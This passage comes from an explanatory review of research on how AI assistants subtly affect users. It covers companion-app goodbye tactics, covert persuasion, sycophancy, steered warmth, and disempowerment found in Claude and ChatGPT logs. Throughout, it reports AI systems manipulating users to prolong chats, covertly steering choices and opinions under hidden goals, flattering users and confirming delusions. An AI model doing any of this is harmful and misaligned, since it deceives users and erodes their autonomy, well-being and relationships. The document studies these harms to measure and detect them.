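De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics they had found in companion apps keep people talking. (The 37% rate given earlier is an average for five apps and excludes a sixth, the wellness app Flourish, which used none of the tactics in 200 goodbyes.) In their first experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a ready-made goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from real apps.

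After the neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When Jessie said she wanted to say "one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 more. The other four tactics, which included pleading and pretending to grab the user's arm, led people to send 0.9 to 1.6 more. Much of the extra conversation was unwilling. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

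A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared "one more thing" with the neutral farewell after chats of 5 and 15 minutes. Chat length made no difference. The appeal made people more curious but didn't increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing.

The neutral farewell closes the conversation, while "one more thing" invites a reply. A harmless question such as "Shall I turn that into a packing list?" might also have kept people chatting for a while. Neither experiment included such a question, so the results don't show how much of the effect comes from manipulation rather than from any open-ended remark.

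### What complaints and satisfaction scores miss

How many people notice influence depends on the task and on how the researchers ask:

| Experiment | What counted as noticing | Share who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | Saying, when asked, that the assistant had tried to influence them | 61% |
| Salvi and colleagues, persuasion | Reporting any bias when asked | 22% |
| Salvi and colleagues, hidden persuasion | Reporting any bias when asked | 15% |
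| Sabour and colleagues, financial decisions | Mentioning it unprompted | 13% (29% with tactics) |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional decisions | Mentioning it unprompted | 8% (10% with tactics) |

The highest figure comes from a choice between two products, where a push towards one is fairly obvious. In a large catalogue, users have less to compare such a push with.

Even these figures overstate how much people notice, because some people report bias whatever the assistant does. In the book experiment, the detection scores imply that about 10% of people reported bias when the chat described every book neutrally. Hidden persuasion raised that to only 15%, but raised the share who chose a sponsored book from 27% to 41%. By the earlier formula, an investigator would need about 180 people per version to detect the steering from their choices, and about 700 to detect it from their reports. A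 company that waits for complaints would do even worse, because few people who vaguely suspect something will write in.

Satisfaction scores can even rise when an assistant behaves worse. In the investment conversations, Akbulut and colleagues' participants rated the model slightly more helpful when it had instructions to manipulate them (4.06 out of 5, against 3.90). Flattery had a similar effect in the user experiments that were part of Cheng and colleagues' comparison of 11 models, discussed earlier. According to The Transmitter, participants trusted sycophantic replies more, were more likely to return to them and often described the models as "objective".

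Users sometimes rate an assistant as less helpful when it uses psychological tactics on them. Of the people who made financial decisions with Sabour and colleagues' neutral version, 97.5% found it helpful, compared with 78.9% for the version that used the tactics. But a manager who saw only the 78.9% would have little reason to worry, because the drop is visible only in comparison with the neutral version.

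More specific questions may detect these harms better. In the policy conversations, the instruction to manipulate did not change ratings of helpfulness but lowered ratings of balance from 3.70 to 3.50, a difference too large to be chance in groups of nearly 1,200. In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 people read one goodbye exchange. They rated "one more thing" as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. Cruder tactics, such as pleading, did make people want to quit, so a company that tracked only cancellations might drop those and keep "one more thing", the most effective appeal.

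### From instructed manipulation to ordinary assistants

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the assistant to manipulate people or gave it a hidden goal. The results show how such an assistant can affect its users, but not how often people encounter one. To estimate the harm from an ordinary assistant, an investigator has to multiply that effect by how often ordinary assistants behave the same way.

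Suppose an assistant steers buyers as the hidden-persuasion version did, but in only 2% of shopping conversations. The effect in those conversations is about 14 percentage points, so the average effect across all shopping conversations is 0.28 points, or 140,000 changed choices in 50 million conversations. Detecting this by comparing the assistant with a neutral version would take about 390,000 conversations per version, instead of the 180 people needed when every conversation contains the steering. Researchers therefore have a good reason to instruct the model to steer in every conversation, as long as nobody reads the resulting effects as estimates of what users normally experience.

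Akbulut and colleagues have some evidence about uninstructed behaviour. They ran conversations about policy between the model and simulated users, and in some of them told the model only to help the user decide. The grader found manipulative cues in 1.9% of those replies, compared with 22.3% when the model had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it also had instructions to manipulate. The last two figures are more than double those with real people, so the 1.9% may also be too high. The grader's mistakes could also account for much of a rate that low.

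The experiments are more informative about assistants that have a commercial goal. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, a hidden goal was enough to shift users' decisions, so a company need not tell its assistant to manipulate users to have this effect. The goodbye appeals are closest to ordinary use because their wording came from apps already on the market.

The stakes in the experiments were also lower than in much of real life. People may be easier to sway about a free book or an imaginary fitness tracker than about their own money. But the participants had only just met the assistant, and someone who has relied on one for a year may trust it more. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses for ethical reasons, so their averages are weak evidence about a vulnerable minority.

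### What a single session leaves out

None of these results shows whether the influence lasts. The book buyers said how likely they were to read their book in the next month, but nobody checked whether they did. A half-point shift in someone's view of the death penalty might disappear within days or last until the next election.

Single-session experiments also don't show how repeated exposure adds up. Suppose a user talks to a companion app once a day and says goodbye in 12% of conversations, about the rate in two of the data sets that De Freitas and colleagues examined. If the app always replied with "one more thing" and kept her for an extra 82 seconds each time, she would lose about an hour a year. She might lose less if she learned after a few times that what follows is never interesting. Or the appeals might work better as she grows attached to the companion, which a comparison of 5-minute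 and 15-minute chats can't reveal. Multiplying a one-session effect by the number of sessions could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the total effect. In an eight-week trial, covert persuasion moved opinions far less than one openly persuasive conversation did.

Finally, researchers paid the participants to complete a minimum number of messages or minutes, whereas a real user who finds an assistant pushy can close it and never come back. Leaving protects those users, but the ones who stay may be those who find the assistant hardest to resist.

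## Trials that follow users for days or weeks

Researchers run longitudinal trials to learn how an assistant's effects on users accumulate. They randomly assign people to versions of the assistant and measure them repeatedly. Between 2025 and 2026, five teams ran trials lasting five days to eight weeks.

### Separating the assistant from the passage of time

Suppose 500 people use a warm, chatty assistant for a month, and their average loneliness rises from 40 to 44 on a 100-point scale. The assistant may be responsible, but so may the month, if it was November. Even the questionnaire could play a part, because people who answer questions about loneliness every week may start to notice it more. Now suppose another 500 people, chosen at random, use a neutral version and go from 40 to 43. Warmth then accounts for only one of the four points:

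treatment effect = (44 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 1

The other three points came with repeated use of either version, and researchers often call this change an exposure effect. The name can overstate the assistant's role, since some or all of the change might have happened without any assistant. Only a comparison with a group that uses no assistant can show how much. If loneliness in that group rises by two points, using any assistant adds one point and warmth adds another.

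Repeated measurements also show when a difference between groups appears. If the gap is present after the first session and stays the same size, people reacted quickly and then stopped changing. A harm that builds up should widen the gap, so researchers fit a line to each person's scores and check whether the slopes differ between groups.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a trial at Google DeepMind to test whether personalising AI assistants makes people feel closer to them. On five consecutive days, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing a topic about relationships, such as setting boundaries. One group's assistant received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the control group's had no information about them. Without a control group, the trial would probably have misled the researchers.

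Closeness rose by an average of 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth, and ratings of the assistant's competence and usefulness rose almost as fast. Personalisation did not significantly affect any of these increases, although people clearly noticed it. If everyone had used the assistant with memory, the researchers would have seen closeness grow every day and might well have attributed the growth to memory.

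Personalisation did have other effects. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the assistant that had memory, though they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take the assistant's advice. The assistant with memory had nothing to remember yet, so the cause was probably its instructions on how to personalise.

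Because the study had no group without AI, even the growth in closeness can't be securely attributed to using an assistant. People may have got used to the rating scales, or found one day's topic more engaging than another's. The same doubt applies to a more worrying result: Akbulut and colleagues report that people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while the questionnaire group stayed as comfortable as before with friends and experts. Random assignment supports the difference between the groups, which was statistically significant only for experts, but it doesn't show that five days with an assistant caused the decline.

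### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a chatbot with a neutral voice or one with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

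In the revised version of the paper, none of these assignments had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The original version had reported some advantages of voice that faded with heavy use. With about 327 people for each way of talking, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about d = 0.22, or 0.16 if starting scores predicted final ones well, so smaller effects may exist.

The more striking result was that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This is only a correlation, because the trial did not assign anyone to heavy use.

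Suppose the chatbot makes nobody lonelier. In the second week of the trial, one participant's boyfriend moves out, and she starts talking to the chatbot for forty minutes a day. By the fourth week she is both a heavy user and lonely. Adjusting for her loneliness score at the start of the trial wouldn't help, because she wasn't lonely then. Her data would look much the same if the chatbot had instead made her lonely by taking up the evenings when she used to phone friends.

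The analysis of ChatGPT logs that appeared alongside the trial can't separate these explanations either. Researchers could separate them by randomising the amount of use, for instance by paying some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for forty.

### Warmth as a dose

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomised how much an assistant behaved like a friend. The researchers added a steering vector, which is a set of numbers, to the internal state of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, while it wrote. They scaled the vector by a multiplier from −1 to +1 to set the dose. At −1 the assistant was cold and formal, while at +1 it joked, expressed emotions and talked as though it had a life of its own.

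Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" changed the behaviour of models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, but changed the steered model's behaviour by less than a quarter of a point. With written instructions, people in a long trial who disliked their version could gradually turn it into another one.

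In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of the assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations and whether people talked about their emotional lives or about British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions a month later.

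The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Scores run from 0 to 100 except where given in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the assistant was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, average | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
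| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. A gambler may still want to play long after he has stopped enjoying it. In the trial, people found the warm versions a little less engaging with each session and the cold ones a little more. Yet sadness at the end of the week's conversations increased, and did so faster with the warm versions.

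Most of that increase had little to do with warmth. Sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the assistant. Based on the researchers' estimate of how the trend varied with dose, the gap in sadness between the warm and cold versions widened by about 0.9 points a week, or less than three points over the trial.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting went up or down. About 23% came to want the assistant more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. For warm, emotional conversations compared with cold, political ones, it was one more person for every 11. These numbers show how widespread the pattern was, which an average can't. But the main classification counted even slight changes, so it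 doesn't identify people with an addiction.

The question itself may also prompt people to say they are sad, so the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the assistant or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. Overall, 44% said goodbye. The odds were twice as high as in the group with a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of that group did so. That comparison is only suggestive because the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to one session or twenty. Within the four-week trial, warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly in how often people said goodbye.

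Some effects seemed to need repetition. Among people who used the AI daily for a month, the warm versions raised their intention to seek AI companionship and their belief that AI is conscious. Among people who had a single session, warmth had no significant effect on either a month later. People within each group were randomly assigned to warm or cold versions, so this evidence is firmer than the comparison of goodbyes.

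### Why the dose matters

Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, about +0.5, and were lower at +1. The researchers suggest that an assistant that is too much like a friend puts people off. They estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, so making a typical model somewhat warmer would have brought it closer to the peak.

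A trial with only two versions can easily miss such a curve. A company that compared +0.5 with +1 would find less attachment to the warmer version and might conclude that warmth is harmless. If it compared 0 with +0.5, it would probably conclude that warmth is harmful. Two versions on either side of the peak could produce equal attachment and make warmth look irrelevant.

Making the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. On a standard test, its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of doses. Participants may therefore have become attached partly to being agreed with.

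Using a warm assistant rather than a cold one for four weeks had no measurable effect on users' health. The 95% interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which excludes average effects larger than a quarter of the size researchers call small. Because the trial compared only warm and cold assistants, it provides little evidence about how using either compares with using no assistant.

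People assigned to talk about their emotions ended up with slightly lower emotional health than those assigned to talk about politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than the single-session group, while the people who discussed politics were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit more than direct damage. The subject of conversation was randomised, but this explanation relies on comparisons with the single-session group, which was recruited separately.

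### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked for harm outside the conversation. In their longest study, 1,364 American adults spent three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or with no assistant. All three versions used GPT-4o, which tends to agree with people anyway, so for the neutral version the researchers had it write a reply and then remove anything validating.

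Participants with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so flattery had more opportunity to do harm than in an average week.

After their conversations, people with the sycophantic assistant felt better and more understood than those with the neutral one. They found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 (d = 0.20). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the sycophantic assistant would be more satisfied about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

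For the woman who complains about her sister, this would mean still going to lunch with her but enjoying it slightly less, and no transcript would contain any sign of the change.

The evidence for it is moderate. Satisfaction was a planned exploratory measure, not one of the main outcomes. Three of the main outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above average) showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups. If the four groups were about the same size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21. The observed effect of 0.20 is close to that limit and could easily shrink in a repeat study.

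It is also unclear which version changed people. The group without an assistant took only the initial and final surveys, but the question about satisfaction was in the surveys in between. Flattery may have lowered satisfaction, or neutral conversations may have raised it.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends and family. People who used the neutral version felt more understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic version, this gap was 0.13 points, and the change in the gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the gap itself was not randomised, so something else could have affected both the gap and satisfaction.

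Another possible explanation is that an assistant that always takes the user's side in a quarrel makes the user think worse of the other person. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people and found no increase in blame after one conversation, though that doesn't rule out an effect after a dozen. In another single-session experiment, with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

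The three-week study also measured whether people would rather get advice from friends and family or from the assistant. People usually preferred friends and family, but the sycophantic version reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral version. The change appeared early and stayed about the same, so it looks more like a quick reaction than a harm that accumulates.

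Giving users a choice probably wouldn't solve the problem. In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled versions and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

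### Eight weeks of covert argument

An assistant could also change its users' opinions gradually. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot and followed them for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

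Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because those experiments assign people to persuasive conversations, whereas a chatbot can't force its users to have one.

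This is strong evidence against the idea that a slanted chatbot inevitably changes its users' political views over time. The covert arguments came up in people's own conversations, as they would with a real slanted assistant. The open conversation showed that opinions about this policy could change and that the survey could detect the change, so stubborn participants or a poor questionnaire can't explain the small effect of the covert arguments.

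The effect of the open conversation would probably still be larger than the covert effect if opinions had time to settle afterward. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36–42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the same fraction of the open conversation's effect of 0.36 remained, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15, still around four times the covert effect.

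Other work also suggests that a slight slant has little influence on political opinions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for one side changed people's views, while informational conversations with models that had only their natural leanings produced no significant change. The interval around the result for natural leanings excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence so far that the persuasion measured in studies occurs in the real world. However, a shift of one percentage point would be very hard to notice there.

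The effect is hard to measure even in a trial of this size. With three equal groups of about 1,050, a simple comparison would give a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations. Adjusting for starting opinions might narrow it to between −0.03 and 0.10. The true effect could therefore be zero or about three times the estimate, but either way it would be much smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

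### What the covert trial leaves open

How far the result applies to other subjects depends on how often people brought up the policy. The 0.034 is an average over everyone assigned to the covert version, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If only one person in ten mentioned it, and the others didn't change, the effect on those who did would be 0.34, about as large as the effect of the open conversation. If everyone discussed the policy every week, covert argument would be very weak.

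The average over everyone is the right number for the question about democracy, because most people spend little time discussing economic policy with a chatbot. Shopping is different, because someone who asks her assistant fifty times a year what to buy raises the subject herself each time and wants a recommendation.

She may also have no existing preference. In the trial, the chatbot argued against a view that the person already held, perhaps for years, but few people have long-standing views about which kettle to buy. In the earlier experiment with e-books, one session of hidden persuasion noticeably changed what people chose. A small effect on political opinions is therefore weak evidence about purchases, and weaker still about whether flattery affects how someone feels about her sister.

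Changes in opinion may not predict changes in action either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. A version of an assistant that barely changes what people think could still change whether they sign a petition, or it could shift their opinions without affecting what they do.

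If the estimate is right, a shift of one percentage point among 50 million users means 500,000 people would answer the question differently, and a campaign might pay a lot for that. The trial's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so the changes in opinion it caused would partly cancel out. A sponsor would push everyone the same way, though some of that effort would go to people who already agreed.

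A covert slant may also be objectionable even when it has little effect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by whether it involves deception. The covert arguments may have contained good reasons, but users didn't know that the chatbot had an aim. Judging the covert and honest approaches only by how far they moved opinions would make the honest one look more dangerous.

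### Why session ratings and later outcomes differ

In both the warmth and the sycophancy trials, people were in a better mood after conversations with the more agreeable version, but their well-being was no better at the end. For sycophancy, this may be partly because the later outcomes have many other causes and are harder to measure. That can't be the main reason in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, whose interval for emotional health allowed for only a tiny average benefit.

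A more plausible reason is that a rating after a session covers only that session. A user can truthfully say that she enjoyed talking to her assistant and felt understood, but her rating won't reflect that she would otherwise have called a friend. It also won't reflect any change in how she judges that friend. If her assistant understands her after two sentences, a friend who needs twenty minutes may begin to seem slow.

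People found the warm versions more engaging, but this advantage shrank by about 0.36 points per session as the novelty wore off. If that rate continued, the advantage would disappear after about 32 sessions, in the seventh week of weekday use. A company that asks people to compare two replies, or surveys them after their first conversation, measures the preference when it is strongest. Kirk and colleagues argue that training on such ratings may be one reason assistants have become so sociable.

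Asking users whether the assistant was helpful, instead of whether they liked it, only partly solves the problem. It worked fairly well in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where users rated warm versions no more helpful than cold ones. They also rated emotional conversations as less helpful over the month, which fits the slightly worse emotional health of the people who had them. But Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic assistant as more helpful, even though they were less satisfied with their social lives. Researchers have to ask about the rest of the user's life to detect that kind of effect.

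The trials had different results on whether people feel increasingly understood. This feeling grew over three weeks with both the sycophantic and the neutral versions of GPT-4o, but declined over four weeks with Llama, and fastest with the warm versions. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so we can't tell which of these mattered. Personalising the assistant by having it remember earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes in both trials that tested it, perhaps because a week or a month of summaries contains little information about someone.

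### Dropout and hidden losses

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but it doesn't control who drops out. In *Tailored to you*, 1,107 people completed the first session and 999 completed all five, a dropout rate of 9.75% in less than a week. Over four weeks, Kirk and colleagues lost about 9% of the people who had at least one conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues lost 15.7% of those with an assistant and 10% of those without one, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because people with an assistant had to complete 12 sessions and the others only two surveys.

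Dropout distorts a comparison most when one version drives away more people than another. If a pushy assistant makes lonely users leave and a neutral one doesn't, the pushy version's remaining users will be less lonely on average at the end of the trial, and that version will appear to be good for them. None of these three teams found a significant difference in dropout between versions. Ibrahim and colleagues also kept people who left in their analysis, using the data those people had provided before leaving.

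Equal dropout rates don't rule out bias, because different kinds of people can leave each group. If the warm assistant had worsened the emotional health of the 9% who left by half a standard deviation, the average harm across everyone in the group would be about 0.045 standard deviations. The final survey would miss all of this harm, because the people most affected would have left before taking it.

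Akbulut and colleagues analysed only the 992 people who finished and passed an attention check. Their closeness to the assistant rose by about 0.6 points on average. If the other 115 people who started had become a full point less close, the average rise across everyone would be about 0.43. Closeness would therefore still have risen under this fairly pessimistic assumption, but by about a quarter less.

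### Paid volunteers who know they are being watched

The researchers paid participants in these trials to come back. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour and Akbulut and colleagues $20, and both added bonuses. Payment keeps dropout low. But as in the single-session experiments, it also keeps people from leaving an assistant they dislike, so the trials may overstate the harm those people would suffer in ordinary life.

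A fixed session schedule probably understates how much the heaviest users talk to an assistant. Someone who talks to her assistant for three hours every night has a very different experience from a participant who talks for ten minutes on weekdays. A trial that assigns sessions also can't show whether an assistant makes people use it more, since the schedule largely determines how much they use it. This is a serious gap because prolonging use is one of the main ways an assistant might cause diffuse harm.

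Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations, and that only some kinds of people are willing to take part. A participant might leave out an affair that she would have told her own assistant about. If participants hold back equally with every version of the assistant, this shouldn't create a false difference between versions. But it could hide a real one if the harm occurs mainly in conversations that people don't want anyone to read.

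General samples also contain few people in crisis. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people with weaker social networks were more affected on the main outcomes. That is reassuring about people who are somewhat isolated, but it is weak evidence about people with delusions or severe depression. Researchers have good reason not to assign such people to a version they suspect is harmful.

### From three weeks to a year

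The longest of these trials lasted eight weeks, but many people have used the same assistant for years, and extrapolating the results that far is mostly guesswork. If the 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction kept growing at its average rate over the three weeks, it would reach 3.3 points after a year, which is hard to believe on a scale that spans only six points. The difference might stay at 0.19, or people might get bored with flattery and recover. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects would intensify or level off.

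A longer trial would help, but the assistant would be out of date by the end. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Researchers would also struggle to keep the control group from using an assistant elsewhere for a year, and any such use would make the two groups more alike and the effect look smaller.

The trial would also need many more people. If it lost 9% of its participants every four weeks, only about 30% would remain after a year. To finish with the 390 people per group needed to detect a small effect, it would have to start with about 1,300 in each.

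## Evidence from conversation logs

A year-long trial would lose most of its participants, but companies already hold years of conversations that people started for their own reasons. Researchers can search these logs for signs of harm without recruiting anyone. But they can't read every conversation, and people who confide in an assistant about a divorce or a diagnosis don't expect strangers to see what they wrote.

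### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

Researchers usually begin with a random sample of conversations, because those that users rate or report differ from the rest. An automated grader labels the sample, and people label a small part of it to measure the grader's errors. The researchers can correct for these errors as described earlier.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's analysis tool Clio to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest and described what the user and the assistant had done. Clio then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting anyone. From these summaries, the researchers learned that some users kept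 asking what to text a romantic interest and sent the answers almost unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues worked from summaries, and noticed during development that some did not quite match the original conversations. The grader also made mistakes that a human reader would probably have avoided. For example, it was meant to flag people who submitted to the assistant's authority, but it also flagged people who made the assistant call them "Master".

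### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The study looked for what it calls situational disempowerment, the extent to which a person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers or acts against her own values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's values, so the grader mostly rated the *potential* for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, there is potential for distortion when a user lets Claude write her break-up message and sends it unchanged, and there is evidence that it happened if she later writes that the message wasn't really her.

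| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions to the assistant, in several areas of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

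Severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. Most often the assistant had agreed too emphatically with something the user already believed, typically about what another person was thinking. Invented facts were seldom the problem.

Less severe cases were much more common. The researchers summarised moderate and severe cases from 7,200 conversations for reality, 7,883 for value judgements and 13,172 for actions. If those were all the cases in the sample, the rates were about 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.9%. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

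The severe rates are less certain than they look. More than 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A rate of 0.076% means about 1,140 conversations. If there were also 6,000 moderate cases and the grader rated a tenth of them one level too high, 600 of the 1,140 would actually be moderate. The first screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, which lowers the measured rates.

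Mild cases matter most for diffuse harm, but the study's main figures leave them out. An assistant that sides a little too readily with a woman against her sister, for example, would probably get a mild rating each time. Sharma and colleagues expect repeated instances to compound, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Even if the figures included mild cases, they would not distinguish fifty such conversations with one woman from one conversation with each of fifty women.

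### A rising trend and favourable ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The mix of people who give ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

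Better models could produce such a trend by themselves. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 troubling ones and 400 in which Claude simply got something wrong. If a better model reduces the 400 to 100 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 700, and the same 50 troubling conversations make up 7.1% of it instead of 5%.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whatever the kind. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. Those signs often included regret. A company that searched only its thumbs-down conversations would therefore find many of the messages users regretted, but could miss users who had adopted false beliefs, such as one who now believes that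 her neighbours are spying on her.

These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply. They are still a reason to be cautious about training assistants on users' immediate approval.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI linked conversations to individual users in the log analysis that accompanied its four-week trial of ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automated graders on more than three million conversations. Some graders checked for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence, and others for specific signs, such as the assistant calling the user by a pet name. No person read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels, attached to an internal user identifier.

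The study focused on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The group included anyone who ranked among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English. For most labels, the majority of these 6,000 had the label in less than 1% of their conversations or in none. The labels appeared regularly only among the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Because heavy voice users are already unusual, the share of all ChatGPT users whose conversations regularly had these labels must be far smaller than a tenth.

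The labels are warning signs and not harms in themselves, since a lonely person who asks for support may benefit from getting it. But they do seem to measure something real, because among about 400 of the heavy users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more of the labels.

Phang and colleagues also fitted a line to the daily rate of labelled conversations for each person with at least 14 days of use. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small minority rose. An average over everyone would have hidden that minority. Some of the rises could be chance, and the logs can't show whether the assistant or something else, such as a bereavement, caused the others.

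### Messages, conversations or users

The same logs can produce very different rates depending on what researchers count. If a service has 10,000 users, 9,900 of them might have 20 conversations each a month, with a grader flagging 1% of those conversations. The other 100 might have 300 each, with the grader flagging half. The flagged share would be 7.4% of all conversations, but averaging each user's own rate would give about 1.5%.

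The grader flags 16,980 of 228,000 conversations, or 7.4%. The average rate per user is 1.5%, which is lower because it gives heavy users the same weight as everyone else. The 1% of users with high rates account for 88% of all flags. A company that published only the 7.4% figure would not reveal this concentration, because the same figure could also result from every user having an occasional, slightly troubling conversation.

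Researchers must also choose how to judge a conversation from its messages. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of messages and one flag is enough to mark a conversation, it will mark about 5% of harmless conversations with five messages and 63% of those with 100. Long conversations would look dangerous merely because they are long. Phang and colleagues warn of this bias, and for the ChatGPT logs they had each grader assess the whole conversation at once.

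### A million words with one user

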